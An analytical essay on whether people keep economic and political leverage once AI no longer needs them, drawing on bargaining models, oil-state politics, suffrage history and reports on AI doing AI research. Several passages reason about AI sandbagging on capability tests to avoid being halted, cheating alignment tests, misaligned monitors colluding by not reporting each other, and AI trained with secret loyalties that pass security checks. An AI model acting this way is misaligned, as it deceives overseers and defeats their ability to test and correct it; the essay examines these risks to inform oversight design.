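An AI that still needs people might promise to treat them well later. Suppose people get a payoff of 0.8 from today's agreement. A more capable AI could give them 0.9 and still do better itself, but once it was strong enough, nothing would stop it from giving them 0.5. If people expect this and can still halt AI development, they will halt it, and both sides will miss out on the larger gains. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain why a declining country may attack a rising one that would rather have peace.

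A binding promise of 0.9 would solve the problem, but only if someone can enforce it against an AI that may by then be much smarter than they are. The terms also depend on which side is stronger when they are agreed, so people would do best to settle them early.

Enough care for people would also solve the problem, but a moderate amount could make it worse. In one example, Mohseni varies how independent and how powerful the later AI is. If the AI doesn't care about people, they halt development in 65% of cases, at a loss to both sides. If its level of care, α, is 0.8, they do so in 86% of cases, because the AI already treats them so well that they have more to lose. The halts disappear only when α passes about 0.995.

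People also have to know when to stop an AI. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable. A capable system then does better by performing badly on tests, as long as it gives up little by hiding its ability and evaluators often miss it. A well-meaning AI has the same reason to hide, because it expects to do good if people let it continue. Poor performance would then be no evidence of whether a system was dangerous, and catching one that hid its ability wouldn't prove that it meant harm.

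Hinton has the same worry and compares it to Volkswagen rigging its cars to pass emissions tests. Mohseni advises against using capability alone to decide when to halt. But if people also tested for alignment, an uncaring AI would have a reason to cheat on those tests.

### When uncaring systems spread

Developers make many versions of an AI, rather than the single one assumed so far, and copy the successful ones. Mohseni considers what happens if versions that keep more resources spread faster. Caring versions would then spread more slowly, because they give some of their resources to people.

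Suppose an aligned version leaves people 20% of its resources and keeps 80%, while a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch misaligned versions 80% of the time and take half of what they have, so the expected penalty is 40%. Misaligned versions die out because they keep only 60% on average, less than the 80% that aligned versions keep.

If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, and the misaligned ones don't report anyone, the penalty weakens as misaligned versions spread.

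| Misaligned share of AI systems | Expected penalty | What a misaligned version keeps | What an aligned version keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 25% | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 75% | 10% | 90% | 80% |

Misaligned versions take over if they make up more than half of the population, but shrink back towards zero if they make up less. A mostly caring population can therefore recover from a small disturbance but not from a large one. It also needs good monitoring. If more capable systems became harder to catch and detection fell to 30%, the expected penalty would be 15% at most, and misaligned versions could spread even from a tiny initial share. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

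According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, Hinton expects caring AI systems to protect people from rogue ones. In this example, they could do so only while they remained the majority. The comparison with mothers is also weaker for a population than for a single AI. Evolution favours mothers who care for their babies because the babies carry their genes, but giving resources to people doesn't help an AI spread in this way.

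Caring systems might also leave it to one another to support people. Each benefits when people do well, whichever system gives up resources to help them, so each would rather another system did it. The most caring systems give the most and grow the slowest. Mohseni shows that if even one system with resources cares too little, people's share can eventually fall to the baseline level or below. One well-aligned AI therefore wouldn't be enough to protect people permanently.

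All this assumes that hoarding resources helps a system spread. At present, developers decide which systems to copy, and customers decide which to pay for. Mohseni counts refusing to copy or pay for a system as a penalty when the reason is misaligned behaviour. A company that discovers its AI has been cheating customers will probably withdraw it. Developers may therefore keep selection working in people's favour as long as they can detect such behaviour and don't profit from it.

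### Leverage and chokepoints

Even if AI depends on people, most people may have no leverage over it. Suppose AI needs a mineral that either of two countries could supply on its own. Each country's payoff was 60 before AI and would be 30 without a deal. If the first asks for 50, the second can offer to supply the mineral for 45, and the first can then drop to 40. Because the AI needs a deal with just one of them, they can keep underbidding each other until they reach 30, half of what each had before AI.

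Mohseni concludes that a group has leverage only if it controls a chokepoint, an input the AI can't buy from anyone else. The two countries would control one if they agreed to sell the mineral together and could stop each other from cheating. Restrepo's workers face a similar problem, since an employer who can replace them with compute won't pay them more than the compute costs.

The owners of a chokepoint could do well while most people did badly. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control an essential input, and they stay above their baseline without any care from the AI until its independence (θ) passes 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI's care (α) to be 0.81 when θ is only 0.5. This gap comes from his assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If the majority matched the owners on both, it would also need no care at θ = 0.5.

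Proposals to control AI through its supply of chips would give leverage over AI to the government or company that controlled the chips. Other people would benefit only if that government or company used the leverage on their behalf.

### Unequal partners in nature

Some highly unequal partnerships in nature have lasted a very long time. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, descend from free-living bacteria, and most of their genes have moved into the host cell's nucleus. People have also kept dogs and sheep for thousands of years.

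Mohseni replies that such relationships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. In the first case, the weaker partner can disappear once it is no longer needed. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after it gained another way to do an essential job, and America lost most of its horses when people stopped needing them. Farmers and sheep are an example of the second case. People could survive under that kind of control, but they would have no more say in their future than sheep do.

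This reply is less convincing if a stronger partner sometimes looks after a weaker one for its own sake, as people do with old dogs that no longer guard or hunt. But these dogs depend on their owners' affection, which fits Mohseni's claim that care must take over when exchange ends.

### Whether AI would leave people alone

Barnett thinks that as people lose influence, AI could harm them more easily but would have less reason to. He compares them to hunter-gatherers, who rarely get in the way of anyone's plans today. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with them might have a reason to fight them.

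Mohseni accepts that people can keep their baseline even after the partnership ends if AI can get everything it wants without touching what they have. In his model, δ is then zero. But AI could make people worse off just by wanting the same land or energy. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across much of the world because they wanted the land, whether or not the hunter-gatherers threatened them. Barnett considers a similar comparison with wild animals, which people often kill by clearing forests, but doubts that AI would treat people that way.

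The disagreement is mostly about how much AI would want. An AI that had limited goals or could easily find resources elsewhere might leave people alone without caring about them, but one with insatiable goals would eventually want people's resources too.

### Law and its enforcers

Hanson hopes that law could protect people from AI that doesn't care about them, as do Salib and Goldstein. In Mohseni's model, law penalizes AI for mistreating people. At full independence with s = 5, the threatened penalty would have to exceed a fifth of the AI's output and grow with that output. The law would also need an enforcer. Mohseni argues that this would have to be either another AI that itself cares about people or a constraint inside the AI, which is a form of alignment.

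This reply overlooks the possibility, suggested in the LessWrong post *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, that AI systems might enforce the law because each fears being robbed next. As these systems became more capable, they could also impose larger penalties on one another, so their threats wouldn't weaken the way human threats would. Mohseni's main results can't represent this because they treat AI as one party. Such a law could work even if the systems didn't care about people, as long as they didn't agree to rob only humans.

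Barnett's critic doubted for a different reason that law would be enough. He argued that most people obey the law because they want to act in ways that people they respect approve of, not because they have calculated the odds of getting caught. This is also why most police officers and judges can be trusted. If everyone were a sociopath, including the police, the same laws might collapse. Barnett replied that people invented property and contracts because these helped them cooperate, and that AI systems in a similar position would have reason to adopt them too.

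Another reader pointed out that companies and states often behave selfishly, yet institutions restrain them fairly well. But companies and states are made up of people, and an accountant may refuse to falsify the books, or tell the police when her manager does. A company run entirely by AI systems would have nobody to do this unless someone had built an AI system that would.

### If AI stays a tool

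The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to remain subservient, however intelligent it becomes, because people set its goals. In Mohseni's terms, that AI would be perfectly aligned with the people who set its goals. The bargain would then be between the people who control AI and everyone else. θ would measure how much the people in control could produce without everyone else, and α would measure how much they cared about everyone else.

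Suppose the owners no longer need anyone's work and have nothing to fear from protests. If other people need a fifth of the resources to stay as well off as they were before AI, they will get it only if the owners care enough to give it. Drago and Laine call this problem the intelligence curse. Russell also warns that companies, elites or countries may try to hoard the benefits of AI.

Human owners may be easier to satisfy than an AI with an open-ended goal, since one person can consume only so much. But some owners want to be the richest or the most powerful, and they might never have enough. Even if the public owned the machines, a majority could neglect a minority whose work and votes it didn't need.

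### Whether independence rises with capability

Mohseni's most general conclusion follows almost directly from how he sets up the model. An AI that doesn't need people, doesn't fear them and doesn't care about them has no reason to give them anything it could use. The model's most useful results are the specific limits it identifies, such as the θ of 0.8 beyond which exchange fails when s is 5.

Mohseni assumes that AI will eventually pass that limit. In the model, capability and independence are separate numbers, and either can rise without the other. He assumes that they rise together, and that growing capability also gives AI more bargaining power and means that people would lose more in a conflict and AI relatively less. He reasons that AI will stop depending on people once it can do all their work and robots can make and run its computers. But new tasks might keep appearing for people,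 or machines might remain unable to do some physical work.

If θ stopped rising at 0.7, exchange could keep people above their baseline indefinitely, however capable AI became, as long as people had enough bargaining power. AI could also raise the limit by making people more productive. If s reached 50, people would need only 2% of the resources, so exchange could work until θ reached 0.98, provided that human work and infrastructure could keep going on that 2%.

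A highly capable AI may still depend on people. It might design better chips than any engineer but need thousands of people to build the factory, repair the machines and keep the power on. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people, as well as what AI can do.

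## Does political power outlast economic usefulness?

Those who expect income and law to replace work assume that voters could still control a government that no longer needed their labour. Kulveit and colleagues assume that voters would gradually lose control. No country has ever run without its people's labour, but some have run without their taxes or military service, and those cases give some idea of what would happen to people's remaining political power.

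### What people can refuse

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made a civil servant called Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Most of the army refused to fight them. But workers went on a general strike, officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him money. He gave up after four days.

Kapp needed the cooperation of people who refused to work for him. Rulers have depended on ordinary people in several ways, and automation would affect each differently.

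| Source of power | An example of its use | What automation would change |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | English kings called parliaments because they needed agreement to new taxes | Most revenue would come from the owners of machines |
| Military service | The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam | Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers |
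| Strikes | Belgium gave all adult men the vote in 1893 after a general strike | Machines would keep working |
| Cooperation of officials and soldiers | German officials ignored Kapp | AI could carry out the orders |
| Votes | Voters remove governments that neglect them | Nothing directly, but a defeated ruler might find it easier to stay |

According to Irwin and colleagues, governments get more revenue from taxes on labour than from any other source. They cite Korinek and Lockwood's formula for the most a government could collect from these taxes as a share of GDP, which can be written as w/(1 + εw). Here w is labour's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when it is taxed. If ε is 1, the limit is 37.5% of GDP when work earns 60% of all income, but only about 9% when work earns 10%. A government could make up the difference by taxing capital, but it would then have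 to bargain with the owners of a few large companies instead of millions of workers.

People don't have to work to have a vote, but a ruler who could do without officials and soldiers would find it easier to ignore election results.

Some governments already seem to turn to AI when people protest. Researchers writing on interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial-recognition AI from China in years of domestic unrest. They found no similar tilt towards such governments in China's exports of other frontier technologies. The trade figures show what governments buy during unrest, but they don't measure whether the technology works.

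### Seizing power without followers

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and his coauthors argue that AI could let one person or a very small group take over a country. A ruler with enough capable AI could do without soldiers, officials, workers, and even the supporters who helped him take power.

Davidson and his coauthors describe three ways AI would make a coup easier, one of which is that a leader could have AI systems made loyal to him personally. In one of their scenarios, a country threatened by a rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so the robots follow some of his illegal orders.

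The head of an AI company who had replaced his staff with obedient AI could also order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the one after it, and eventually the army might buy robots that passed every security test and still served him. Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or hack into the army's. They might not need to control much of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

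In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson distinguishes between taking over an existing army, building a private one, and winning an election and then dismantling the checks on one's power. Voters would find the last the hardest to recognise, since they would have chosen the leader themselves.

People could therefore lose political power well before they lost their jobs. A leader could automate the army and the ministries while bakers, nurses and engineers were still at work. Strikes could still hurt him, as they hurt Kapp, so he would be safest waiting until machines could do the strikers' jobs too. If a country instead automated its economy but kept human soldiers, strikes would be useless, but soldiers could still refuse orders.

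All this depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when Davidson and his coauthors wrote. They think developers and governments could greatly reduce the risk. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup and check it for secret loyalties. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person commanded enough of it to take over.

If AI could be made to put the law first, it might protect elections better than people do. Most German soldiers neither joined nor stopped the 1920 coup, whereas robots that put the law first would all refuse an illegal order. But Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards while gaining power. Voters would have to insist on them early, while the leader still needed people to carry out his orders.

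A state could also become too weak to protect its citizens. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) builds on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that freedom survives in a "narrow corridor", where neither the state nor society overpowers the other. AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction, by giving the state enormous powers of surveillance or by eroding its legitimacy. Citizens would gain little from their vote if their government couldn't make a powerful AI company obey the law.

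### Evidence from oil states

Kulveit and colleagues liken a government funded by AI companies to a rentier state. Political scientists have long asked whether oil makes such states less democratic. Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, both inside and outside the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but crops and other commodities didn't. This fits the idea that rulers listen to the people they need, since pumping oil takes far fewer workers than harvesting coffee.

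Ross tested several explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, which makes people less inclined to demand a say. They can also spend more on police and soldiers. Growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that tend to lead to democracy, such as better education and more specialised jobs. AI revenue could just as easily have the first two effects.

But comparing countries with one another can mislead. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it exported any oil, so its lack of democracy may have older causes. *A Reappraisal of the Resource Curse* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008) therefore compared countries with their own past. It used historical data, some from the nineteenth century, to test whether a country became less democratic as it grew more dependent on oil and minerals. One measure of dependence was the percentage of government revenue that came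 from these resources. The paper found no link between dependence and either the loss of democracy or less complete transitions to it.

Ross and the economist Jørgen Juel Andersen later replied that for much of that history, foreign companies had kept most of the profits. Governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s, and when Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data, they found that oil had held back democracy from about 1980. If they are right, the effect depends on whether the money reaches the government. A government that taxed AI companies heavily, or owned them, would then be more like an oil state than one that let them keep their profits.

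Norway and Alaska have both kept their democracies despite their oil. All Norwegian men could vote by 1898 and all women by 1913, decades before the country found its large offshore fields in 1969. Alaska was already a US state when companies discovered its largest field in 1968. Both put part of the money into public funds. In each place, voters and courts could decide what to do with the windfall. The autocratic Gulf monarchies had no such institutions when their oil money arrived.

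*Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* quotes a similar explanation from Moisés Naím, a former Venezuelan minister, who blames the combination of plentiful oil and weak public institutions. Venezuela only partly fits this explanation. It became a democracy in 1958, when it already depended on oil, and stayed one for four decades before Hugo Chávez and his successor dismantled it. The age of Norway's democracy may not be the only reason the country did well, since it also had wealth and well-run public services before it had oil.

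Voters may lose government payments even if they keep their political power. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year.

Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose governments have given citizens free healthcare and many public jobs. Irwin and colleagues are wrong to claim that most people there live in "abject poverty" because these states don't need them, a claim they also make about Venezuela. Saudi Arabia and Oman show that people can live fairly well on a ruler's income with little power over him, at least while the money lasts and he wants to keep them quiet.

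The oil evidence is also a limited guide to AI because oil can replace taxes, but it can't fight, run a ministry or treat the sick. Norway still needs Norwegians to do those things, and the Gulf monarchies need soldiers and officials, even if foreigners do much of the other work. If oil weakens democracy, it does so by removing only one of the ways rulers depend on people, and if it doesn't, people may have kept their power because rulers still needed them in other ways.

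### How ordinary people got the vote

The history of the vote suggests that rulers might share power with people they don't need if they fear revolution, but might not otherwise. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this fear led Western elites to extend the vote in the nineteenth century. Britain's Reform Act of 1832, for example, followed riots in several cities. Their theory also explains why the rich gave people votes instead of money.

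Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which the poor get 20. A revolt would badly damage the economy but still leave the poor with 35 a year. The rich offer them 50 not to revolt. But the poor can organise a revolt in only one year out of ten, and they know the rich will go back to paying 20 in the other nine. The offer therefore averages 23 a year, less than they would get by revolting, so they revolt. If the rich give them the vote instead, the poor can vote themselves 50 every year. The rich keep the other 50, which is more than a revolt would leave them.

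Suppose robots could put down revolts so well that the poor would end up with only 10 if they revolted. They wouldn't revolt even if they otherwise got only 20, so the rich would have no reason to offer them anything. People who already had the vote would be in a better position than people who had to win it, but only if the vote were hard to take away, and the same robots would make taking it away easier.

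Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offer a rival explanation, that much of the British elite wanted reform because it would improve government. When few people could vote, politicians won elections by doing favours for small groups. Favours became too expensive as the electorate grew, so politicians competed by offering things that everyone could use, such as clean water and sewers. Britain's fast-growing cities badly needed both. On this account, a rich minority could have reason to keep elections even if it had nothing to fear from the poor, because elections give it better government. That reason would weaken if the minority could buy what it needed from AI.

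Neither theory fits every case. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, after a campaign of petitions and with no threat of revolution. That is hard to explain unless some of the men in parliament were persuaded. But women's work mattered a great deal to New Zealand's economy, so even this case doesn't show what happens to people whose work nobody needs.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026), an essay published by the Institute for Law & AI, is more optimistic. Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis, but wages are now far higher than in his day, inequality is lower and more people have political power. The essay credits liberal institutions, especially democratic government, which created the welfare state for people whom growth would have left behind. Nobody could have predicted the details, so the right institutions for AGI may still appear even though nobody can describe them now.

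They may appear late, however. Irwin and colleagues point out that real wages in Britain stagnated from about 1790 to 1830, an entire working life for many people, while output per worker rose rapidly. Industry also needed huge numbers of workers throughout the period in which they won the vote and the welfare state, so the history would look much the same whether democracy or the demand for labour had mattered more.

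### Competition between states

Morgan MacInnes, Allan Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel argue in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024) that a government could want to look after its people and still fail because a harsher rival was stronger. Schaeffer summarised the argument from MacInnes's talk at the first Post-AGI workshop. The way a society organises itself affects both how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies. Over time, competition eliminates the weaker forms of organisation, even if people were happier under them.

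A new technology can therefore make people worse off even if it could have made them better off. Suppose that a state survives only if it is at least 80% as strong as its strongest rival, and that AI makes two new kinds of state possible.

| Kind of state | People's welfare | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Present democracy | 8 | 10 |
| Automated state that looks after people | 9 | 11 |
| Automated state that neglects people | 3 | 15 |

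The automated state that looks after people is better than today's democracies in both respects. But once a neglectful state with a strength of 15 exists, a state needs a strength of at least 12 to survive, and only neglectful states are that strong.

*The Intelligence Curse* retells two of the article's historical examples, bronze and iron weapons. Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers dominated the battlefield and power became centralised. When smiths learned to work iron, states could arm much of the population, and economic inequality fell. AI weapons might resemble bronze if they need rare chips and enormous factories, or iron if anyone can build a cheap drone, although even cheap drones wouldn't make governments need soldiers again.

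In recent centuries, competition has mostly rewarded states that treated people well. *Institutions, Technology, and Prosperity*, Acemoglu's Nobel lecture (2025), shows a strong association across countries between the rule of law and income per head. Wealth and good laws may each support the other, but a state that wanted to be rich and strong has had little reason to give up good laws. Drago and Laine fear that AGI would change this.

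Schaeffer couldn't tell whether MacInnes's talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The premises are hard to deny, but we can't infer from them how much strength a state would lose by looking after people. If a comfortable life for everyone took half of a country's output, a neglectful rival of the same size would have twice as much left for weapons. If growth reduced the cost to 1% of output, the caring state would have 99% as much left as its rival, and would easily survive under the 80% rule.

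The pressure also depends on conditions abroad. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion, so governments that feel threatened may automate faster than they would like. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defence is much easier than attack, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. If AI made countries easier to defend, they could spend more on their people.

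Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, spoke right after MacInnes. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* calls his talk a "direct rebuttal" and reports his conclusion that if there are only two states, they can reach an equilibrium that maintains welfare. He used evolutionary game theory, which assumes that successful strategies spread and identifies those that can resist a challenger once everybody has adopted them. The organisers' summaries don't give his game's payoffs, so the following game is an illustration, not Patell's own.

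Suppose two states choose each year whether to look after their people or squeeze them to pay for weapons. If both look after their people, each gets 10. If only one squeezes, it gets 15 by bullying the other, which gets 2. If both squeeze, each gets 4. If each state looks after its people until the other stops, and squeezes from then on, neither has a reason to squeeze first. A state that did would get 15 in the first year and 4 in the second, a total of 19 instead of 20, and would lose another 6 every year after that.

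This works only if each state can see what the other is doing and respond in time. If a year's lead in AI were enough to conquer the other side, the first state to squeeze its people would win before the other could punish it. Leaders also have to care about more than the next year. Even then, the game's good equilibrium is not guaranteed. Two states that already squeeze their people could stay that way, because neither would gain by being the first to stop.

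More states make the good outcome harder to keep. Suppose each state has a 5% chance per decade of getting a government that squeezes its people whatever the others do. The chance of at least one such government in a decade is about 10% with two states, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. If all the other states respond by squeezing their own people, one such government ruins the arrangement. They could punish only the offender, for instance by cutting off its chip supply, but each would prefer to leave the expense to another state. The Schwartz Reisman Institute presents the two-state case as one example of the conditions under which Patell's result holds, so it may hold under others too.

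A single dominant state would not face this pressure. The economists Levine and Modica, who model competition between societies over many centuries, find that one state dominates less of the time when outsiders have more influence. A state that dominated the whole world would have no outsiders. It could treat people well without falling behind competitors, but people would have no rival state to flee to.

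### Pensioners and children

Most rich countries spend heavily on people who do no paid work. If governments served people only for their labour, they would have little reason to keep paying pensioners, who have mostly finished working. They would have more reason to look after children, who will work later.

According to official US figures, poverty among people aged 65 and over fell from about 25% in 1970 to 15% in 1982, while among children it rose from about 15% to 22%. The demographer Samuel Preston drew attention to this contrast in 1984 and suggested that politics was part of the reason, since old people vote and children don't. This is some of the best evidence that votes can protect people after they stop working.

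But pensioners have workers' support as well as their own votes. Their adult children would have to support them if the state didn't, and most workers hope to draw a pension one day. Children likewise have parents who vote, pay taxes and could go on strike. In both cases, people who produce a lot have strong reasons to defend people who produce little. After AGI, nearly everyone would produce little, and the only producers left to defend them would be machines and whoever owned them.

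Disabled people who can't work have been less secure. Nazi Germany murdered around 250,000 disabled people, whom its propaganda described as a burden on everyone else. The victims could no longer vote the government out, and the law didn't protect them. What little protection they got came from relatives and clergy, whose support the regime wanted. After they protested, Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing in August 1941, apparently because he was worried about wartime morale, but doctors continued to kill patients by other means.

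Pensioners have kept their income where elections worked, and disabled people lost their lives after elections had ended. Both facts fit the view that votes matter more than economic usefulness, but they don't show whether elections would keep working if nobody were useful.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could learn more from countries that lose one source of popular power at a time. Guyana, a small democracy with a history of disputed elections, began producing oil in December 2019 and soon relied on it for much of its revenue. If its voters can still remove a government that spends the money badly, that will count against the idea that rulers listen only to taxpayers. If they can't, Norway's success will look more like the result of a long democratic history, which many countries won't have when AGI arrives.

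Military service offers a similar test. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and many European countries did so after the Cold War. If military service gave ordinary people much of their influence, governments that ended the draft should have become less responsive to them, relative to governments that kept it. Researchers would have to separate this effect from the effects of other changes, such as the decline of trade unions, which happened in many of the same countries at about the same time.

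No such study can show what happens when people lose the leverage of taxes, strikes and military service all at once. But elections could still decide who governs if the machines that replaced officials and soldiers obeyed the law even when a ruler broke it. Evaluators could test this before an army bought the machines, by giving them a simulated order from a head of state who had lost an election and refused to leave office.

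## How far does AI still depend on people?

People have a good chance of keeping paid roles and some bargaining power if AI continues to depend on them. Otherwise, they will have to rely on their votes, the law or AI that cares about them. Nobody can directly measure how much AI could do alone, because nobody has run an economy, or even a large data centre, without people. But researchers can look separately at each thing people now do for AI. People do research, check software, make chips, build data centres and power stations, repair equipment, oversee AI's work and buy what it helps to produce.

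### Research

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research AI does. The figures are self-reported, and both companies sell the AI they describe.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 5 developed by Epoch. AI "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without anyone involved, and Claude hadn't reached that level in any area Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that letting AI evaluate AI's work is risky.

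OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For every day its research staff work, AI agents (systems that can carry out a series of steps on their own) run for the equivalent of 3.1 working days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still choose what to research. OpenAI hopes to progress from an automated intern to an automated researcher by March 2028.

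An independent study from July 2026 had less favorable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two unpublished papers. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing capacity for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They rejected both, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

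The agents did all the engineering without help, but their judgement was poor. They proposed ideas much like the original authors', then tested them on small datasets that couldn't settle the question. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of trying a different approach.

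Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues retried one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

The study doesn't contradict the companies' figures, because much research consists of well-defined tasks, such as rerunning a published experiment to check its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI systems could do this about 20% of the time on a standard test in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. An AI can lead many such tasks and still need a person to decide which experiments are worth running.

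The newest evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that people still control the research and use AI mostly as an assistant.

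The estimate is uncertain. METR's main figure is 1.9 times the earlier pace, but other analyses of the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons why the main figure might be too high: the tests favour tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow during METR's comparison period. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

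In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and question framing of an earlier staff survey when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May.

Even if the staff were right about the tasks they had in mind, Anthropic as a whole would speed up by less than 12 times. If they did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed, the whole job would take about half as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The slow part might be human judgement or waiting for computers to finish an experiment. METR saw nothing that would clearly prevent further progress over the next year, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident.

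### Software

AI may have replaced more human work in programming than in any other field. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code it adds to its systems, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review is now the bottleneck. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, each engineer contributes about five times as many code changes as six months earlier. Anthropic's researchers caution that an increase in the amount of code doesn't necessarily mean the code is better.

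Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* says Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of each session waiting for human input. The share of sessions that staff devote to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These figures are self-reported.

An AI agent may wait for a person's answer because it would make a mistake without one, or because the company wants a person to approve what it does. Only the first reason shows that AI needs people, since the company could remove the second by changing its rules. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to let agents continue without an answer and see how often they failed. Kirgis and colleagues ran a similar test on research work twice, and the agents failed both times.

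People may also need one another less. OpenAI used to hold regular sessions where specialists helped researchers fix failed experiments. It reports that attendance has fallen and that one team has stopped holding them, because agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting.

### Jobs

If employers need people much less, there should be fewer jobs. So far, the clearest signs of this are among young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was putting people out of work across the economy.

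In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of companies, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis drew on this survey in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

These figures differ because they measure different things. The Census survey counts a company as using AI whether one employee asks a chatbot for advice or agents have taken over a whole department. The study of young workers covers a small group that AI is especially likely to affect. If that group made up 2% of all workers, a 19% shortfall would reduce total employment by only about 0.4%. Companies can also stop hiring long before they lay anyone off, so people looking for their first job would notice before current employees do.

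Anthropic's hiring fits this pattern. NDTV reports that the junior share of its new technical staff fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025. But the number of juniors hired may not have fallen, because the company has tripled in size in a year and its technical hiring grew. At those rates, a company that hired 100 technical staff one year and 300 the next would have hired 27 juniors each year.

In November 2026, Anthropic published interviews with 58 of its customers. According to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, only two had laid off employees because of automation, though five had dismissed people who refused to use AI. About two-thirds had hired fewer people because of AI, and ten had hired more. One law firm found that junior lawyers were learning less because AI wrote the first drafts, so it had them edit the drafts with senior colleagues. These companies chose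 to buy Anthropic's products and talk about them, so they may not be typical.

The number of people a company employs is only a rough guide to how much it depends on them. A company can keep staff it no longer needs because dismissing them is expensive or because its managers like them. It can also automate work and then find that it still needs people, as Starbucks did.

### Chips, power and repairs

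AI also depends on physical work. The most advanced chips require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML, a Dutch company, has been the only maker of these machines. Each has more than 100,000 parts and ships in dozens of containers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has made most of the world's most advanced chips.

In 2023, TSMC postponed the opening of its first Arizona factory by about a year, saying it couldn't find enough people there who knew how to install the equipment. It sent technicians from Taiwan. Local unions disputed that there was a shortage, but neither side suggested that machines could do the work.

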